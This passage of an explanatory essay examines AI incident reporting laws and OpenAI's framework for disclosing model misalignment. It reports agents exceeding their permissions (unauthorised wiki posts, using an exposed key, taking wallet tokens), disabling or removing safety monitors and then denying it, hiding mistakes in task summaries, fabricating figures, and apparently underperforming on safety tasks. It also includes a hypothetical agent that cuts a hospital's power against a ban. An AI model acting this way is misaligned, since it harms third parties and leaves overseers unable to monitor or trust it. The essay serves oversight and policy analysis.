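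The argument matters most when harm can't be undone. A company that overpays a refund can recover the money and set a better limit, but if it permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, it might have no chance to apply the lesson. Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

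Supporters of incident reviews can reply that near misses teach the same lessons before anyone is harmed. Whether they do depends on how many near misses a company needs. Suppose the guardrails let 1 in 100 forbidden attempts through, and the company removes the cause only after ten attempts. The chance that at least one of the ten gets through is

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

That risk is tolerable for refunds but far too high for irreversible harm. If the company acted after the first attempt, the chance would be 1%. A second guardrail that also misses 1 in 100 would reduce the risk over ten attempts to about 0.1%, but only if the two guardrails fail independently. If both tend to miss the same disguised command, the second adds very little. The reply therefore works best for companies that already have the redundancy Robinson asks for.

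It also assumes that people act on the warnings. OpenAI's staff noticed related agent behaviour three times before the Hugging Face breach, but the work continued. This supports Robinson's criticism of the company's culture more than his criticism of learning from failures, because the lesson was available and OpenAI didn't use it in time.

A catastrophe may have no close precursors, or its precursors may not resemble it. Hospitals face a similar problem with suicide. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, cites the argument that root-cause analysis is poorly suited to such rare and complex events.

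Testing in advance has limits as well. To claim that a catastrophic action happens in fewer than 1 in a million sessions, a developer would need 3 million clean trials. At five cents each, the trials would cost $150,000, which a large company can easily afford. But Robinson also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. If so, the trials aren't representative, and running more of them won't help.

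OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, because the company acted on test results before the public had the model. The training pause after the Hugging Face breach is weaker support, since the harm had already happened. Robinson's comparison with aviation and nuclear engineering also has a weakness. As Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes, both fields learned much of their caution from disasters, some more than half a century ago. AI developers can borrow the resulting principles, such as independent layers of protection, but they don't yet have a comparable record of how their own systems fail.

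Robinson is right that correcting failures can't be the main protection against irreversible harm. Investigations are still useful for failures a company can recover from, and for finding weak barriers before a more serious failure occurs. The refund shop can apply this distinction before launch by checking which of the agent's permitted actions it could not reverse. It can set a refund limit and improve it after an incident. But if the agent has no need to send the customer database to an outside address, the shop should remove its access to the full database on the first day, without waiting for a blocked attempt.

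## Reporting incidents to regulators and the public

If the refund agent sent the customer database to an outside address, the shop would have to report the leak outside the company. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives a business 72 hours to notify the authorities. Laws written for AI apply to far fewer companies, and the main ones don't cover the shop. They cover developers of the most powerful models and suppliers of systems for sensitive uses, and they mostly require a report only after serious harm.

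### Four sets of reporting rules

The EU AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*. An event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the act places this duty on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run an electricity network. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for any other incident.

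The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The code has the same deadlines as Article 73 for incidents involving infrastructure or deaths. It also gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The period starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

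California's SB 53 uses the term *critical safety incident* and lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

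New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | No practical effect yet |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In use since August 2025 |
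| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, as the governor's office announced at the signing in December 2025 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has no practical effect yet because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed its rules for those systems in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review. A developer with a serious incident in December 2026 would therefore report under the EU code, SB 53 or both.

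### A blocked violation and a harmful miss

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells an agent built on it that helps run electricity networks in Europe and the United States. The company has signed the EU code. The agent tries to prevent an overload by cutting power to a hospital, which its instructions forbid, but a permission check blocks the command. A month later it tries again at another hospital. This time no guardrail blocks the command, the power goes off for an hour and a patient dies.

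The company assigns both events the same severity level because it bases severity on the harm the action would cause if nothing stopped it. The external rules treat the two events very differently. The table assumes all four rules are in force.

| Rules | The blocked command | The patient's death |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report | Report within 10 days |
| EU code | No separate report | Report within 10 days |
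| SB 53 | No report, unless the agent also deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days if this counts as loss of control |
| RAISE Act | As under SB 53 | Report within 72 hours if this counts as loss of control |

The American laws may not cover the death, because they cover a single death only if it results from misuse of the weights or from loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades its user's controls. An agent that ignores an explicit ban might fit that definition. If an employee had mistakenly told the agent to cut the power, the patient would still have died, but the company could reasonably argue that it never lost control. The EU rules would require the company to report the death in either case.

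Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act can require a report on a near miss by itself. If the agent had altered its logs to hide the blocked command, the deception clause might apply, but the company would have to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had "materially" increased. Under the EU code, a developer that reports a serious incident should include data on related near misses. The regulator would therefore learn of the first blocked command only after the patient had died.

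Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want mandatory reports on all incidents and near misses. A duty that broad would bring any authority more reports than it could handle. A duty limited to serious forbidden actions that the system itself attempted, as in the triage rule for the refund shop, would produce far fewer. In the meantime, the public AI Incident Database accepts voluntary reports from anyone and counts near harm as an incident.

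### The analysis a report has to contain

Providers often can't find a cause within fifteen days, and almost never within two, so Article 73 lets them file an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement makes copying a system before repairing it even more important.

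The EU code requires more analysis than the other three sets of rules. The developer must describe the chain of events and provide a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The early questions in the European Commission's template for these reports are quite open, such as "What is the likely cause?" Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. For example, a developer could answer "The model hallucinated." They also point out that the template's "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

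SB 53 requires so little analysis that a developer could comply fully without knowing why its model failed. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short, plain description.

A company shouldn't base the depth of its investigation on whether the law requires a report. OpenAI defines safety incidents broadly for internal use, then separately checks whether it must legally report them. That check has to start on the day the incident opens, because the legal deadlines apply even if the investigation is unfinished.

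### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, an old website for German software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents (The Next Web gives 18,000) and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

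The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It said it had regarded the posts as *misalignment* (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints) and as similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which there was an established procedure. It also said that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised one within weeks.

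The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU code, but agrees that the wiki posts don't fit it cleanly. Nobody is known to have suffered harm to health, property or rights, and posting on a wiki needn't involve a break-in. The posts don't obviously fit SB 53 either, which covers deception without harm only if the model deceived its developer and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Yet thousands of unplanned posts on someone else's website are a warning that agents can act outside their limits.

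Because of the gap in the rules, OpenAI may not have owed any regulator a report, but that doesn't explain why it told nobody else when it had published other findings about misalignment. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson replied that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which leaves open whether anyone had discouraged publication.

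### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published its standard on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. They place the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes as follows:

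| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations | No fixed timetable |

*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a larger investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, and that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the reviewers wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

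Each report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it plans to do. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited to collect several cases in one document. OpenAI now intends to publish even when it hasn't explained or fixed the behaviour. This is an improvement for other developers, who can check their own systems for the same problem without waiting for OpenAI to solve it.

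OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In two of them, models wrote misleading or unauthorised instructions into the summaries they use to continue long tasks, in one case to hide mistakes. In a third, a model used a login key that someone had exposed online, then invented the figures it couldn't find. The others involved files uploaded to public websites without permission and agents that communicated through a shared software repository.

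OpenAI cautions that these are individual cases and don't show how often its models misbehave. For example, it found 27 altered summaries in one case, but calculating a rate would also require the number of summaries it checked. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* adds that the six are an initial set and don't cover every case OpenAI knows about.

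### Whether OpenAI has met its targets

The first six reports were slow by the new standard. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates on which OpenAI discovered most of them, and the delays follow from those:

| Discovered | Weekdays until publication on 16 September |
|---|---|
| 25 May | 82 |
| 9 July | 49 |
| 9 August | 28 |

Even the quickest took more than twice the 12-day target, although the targets didn't exist at the time.

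OpenAI did much better in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes a report published on 20 October about two internal coding tasks. On 3 October, an agent switched off safety alerts, and on 6 October another agent removed its own monitor and then denied it. The report came 12 weekdays after the first event and 10 after the second, so OpenAI met the target for a minor investigation no matter when the clock started. If the cases counted as ready for disclosure, the six-day target applied, and OpenAI met it only if the clock started on 12 October or later.

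OpenAI published this report without knowing the cause, as it had promised. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company was still assessing whether its models have a broader tendency to avoid monitoring. The second agent's denial is closer than the wiki posts to the deception that SB 53 covers. It is debatable whether removing one monitor from a coding project materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and the law initially leaves such judgements to the developer.

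A publication target doesn't measure how long a failure went unnoticed. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* describes a model that took tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on a test network on 26 June, to pay for a task it couldn't otherwise finish. The tokens had no real value, but the model had no permission to use them and didn't mention them in its final report. OpenAI found the case on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to older records. If OpenAI counts from discovery, it could publish within six business days and still do so more than three months after the event.

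### Candour and legal exposure

A frank incident review can become evidence against the company that wrote it. According to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. If a review stated that staff noticed a dangerous behaviour in June and let the work continue, other developers would learn more from that admission than from pages of technical detail, but a claimant's lawyer would also quote it. This may be one reason OpenAI disclosed so little about its own decision of 27 June, though the company hasn't said that it was.

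Not reporting an incident carries legal risks too. The wiki posts were public, and after the researchers found them, attention turned to what OpenAI's leaders had known. A company under an order to preserve evidence also can't count on its logs staying private.

OpenAI's framework handles this conflict least well in the most important cases. A model that fabricates figures in a training exercise creates little liability, and OpenAI aims to disclose such a case within days. If a model harms another organisation, the case normally goes to the track with no timetable. There are good reasons to delay publishing the details, because the victim may need to close a security hole before attackers read about it. But OpenAI could still promise a short notice within a fixed period, giving the date, the kind of behaviour and whether it affected an outsider, and publish the analysis later. The EU rules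 already work this way.

Lawmakers can also make candour less risky for developers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a competitor or claimant can't simply request them. From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. These rules probably make developers franker with the regulator, but they give other engineers much less to learn from than OpenAI's own reports do.

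Aviation regulators waive penalties for promptly reported mistakes, and a similar waiver is appealing for AI near misses that hurt nobody. It would be harder to justify for an attack on another company, and if regulators did waive the fines, the victim should still have a right to compensation.

### OpenAI's power to classify its own cases

OpenAI's staff decide whether a flagged case counts as misalignment, which track it takes and whether to tell the public. An overruled employee can appeal only to senior leaders, and if Reuters is right, some of those leaders knew about the wiki and said nothing. thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that no set of rules can withstand people determined to game it, so a company also needs a culture that respects the purpose of the rules.

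OpenAI has also used this power to publish unflattering results. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by thezvi, discusses another of its reports. In a coding test, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. A researcher quoted in the post says there is no evidence that the model underperformed strategically. No reporting law clearly required OpenAI to publish the result, and a company interested only in its reputation would have kept it private.

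Still, outsiders can see only the cases that OpenAI chose to release. They would also need to know how many cases employees flagged, how many went to each track and how many the reviewers decided not to publish. Those counts wouldn't reveal security details or name anyone. An independent reviewer could then check a sample of the unpublished cases to see whether OpenAI had good reasons to withhold them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read more than a thousand raw transcripts after the Hugging Face breach, so such access is clearly possible.

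The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. This matters across the industry because Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. A shared definition would let an outside reviewer tell when a company had assigned a case to the wrong track, whereas under the current framework the reviewer could only disagree with the company's judgement.
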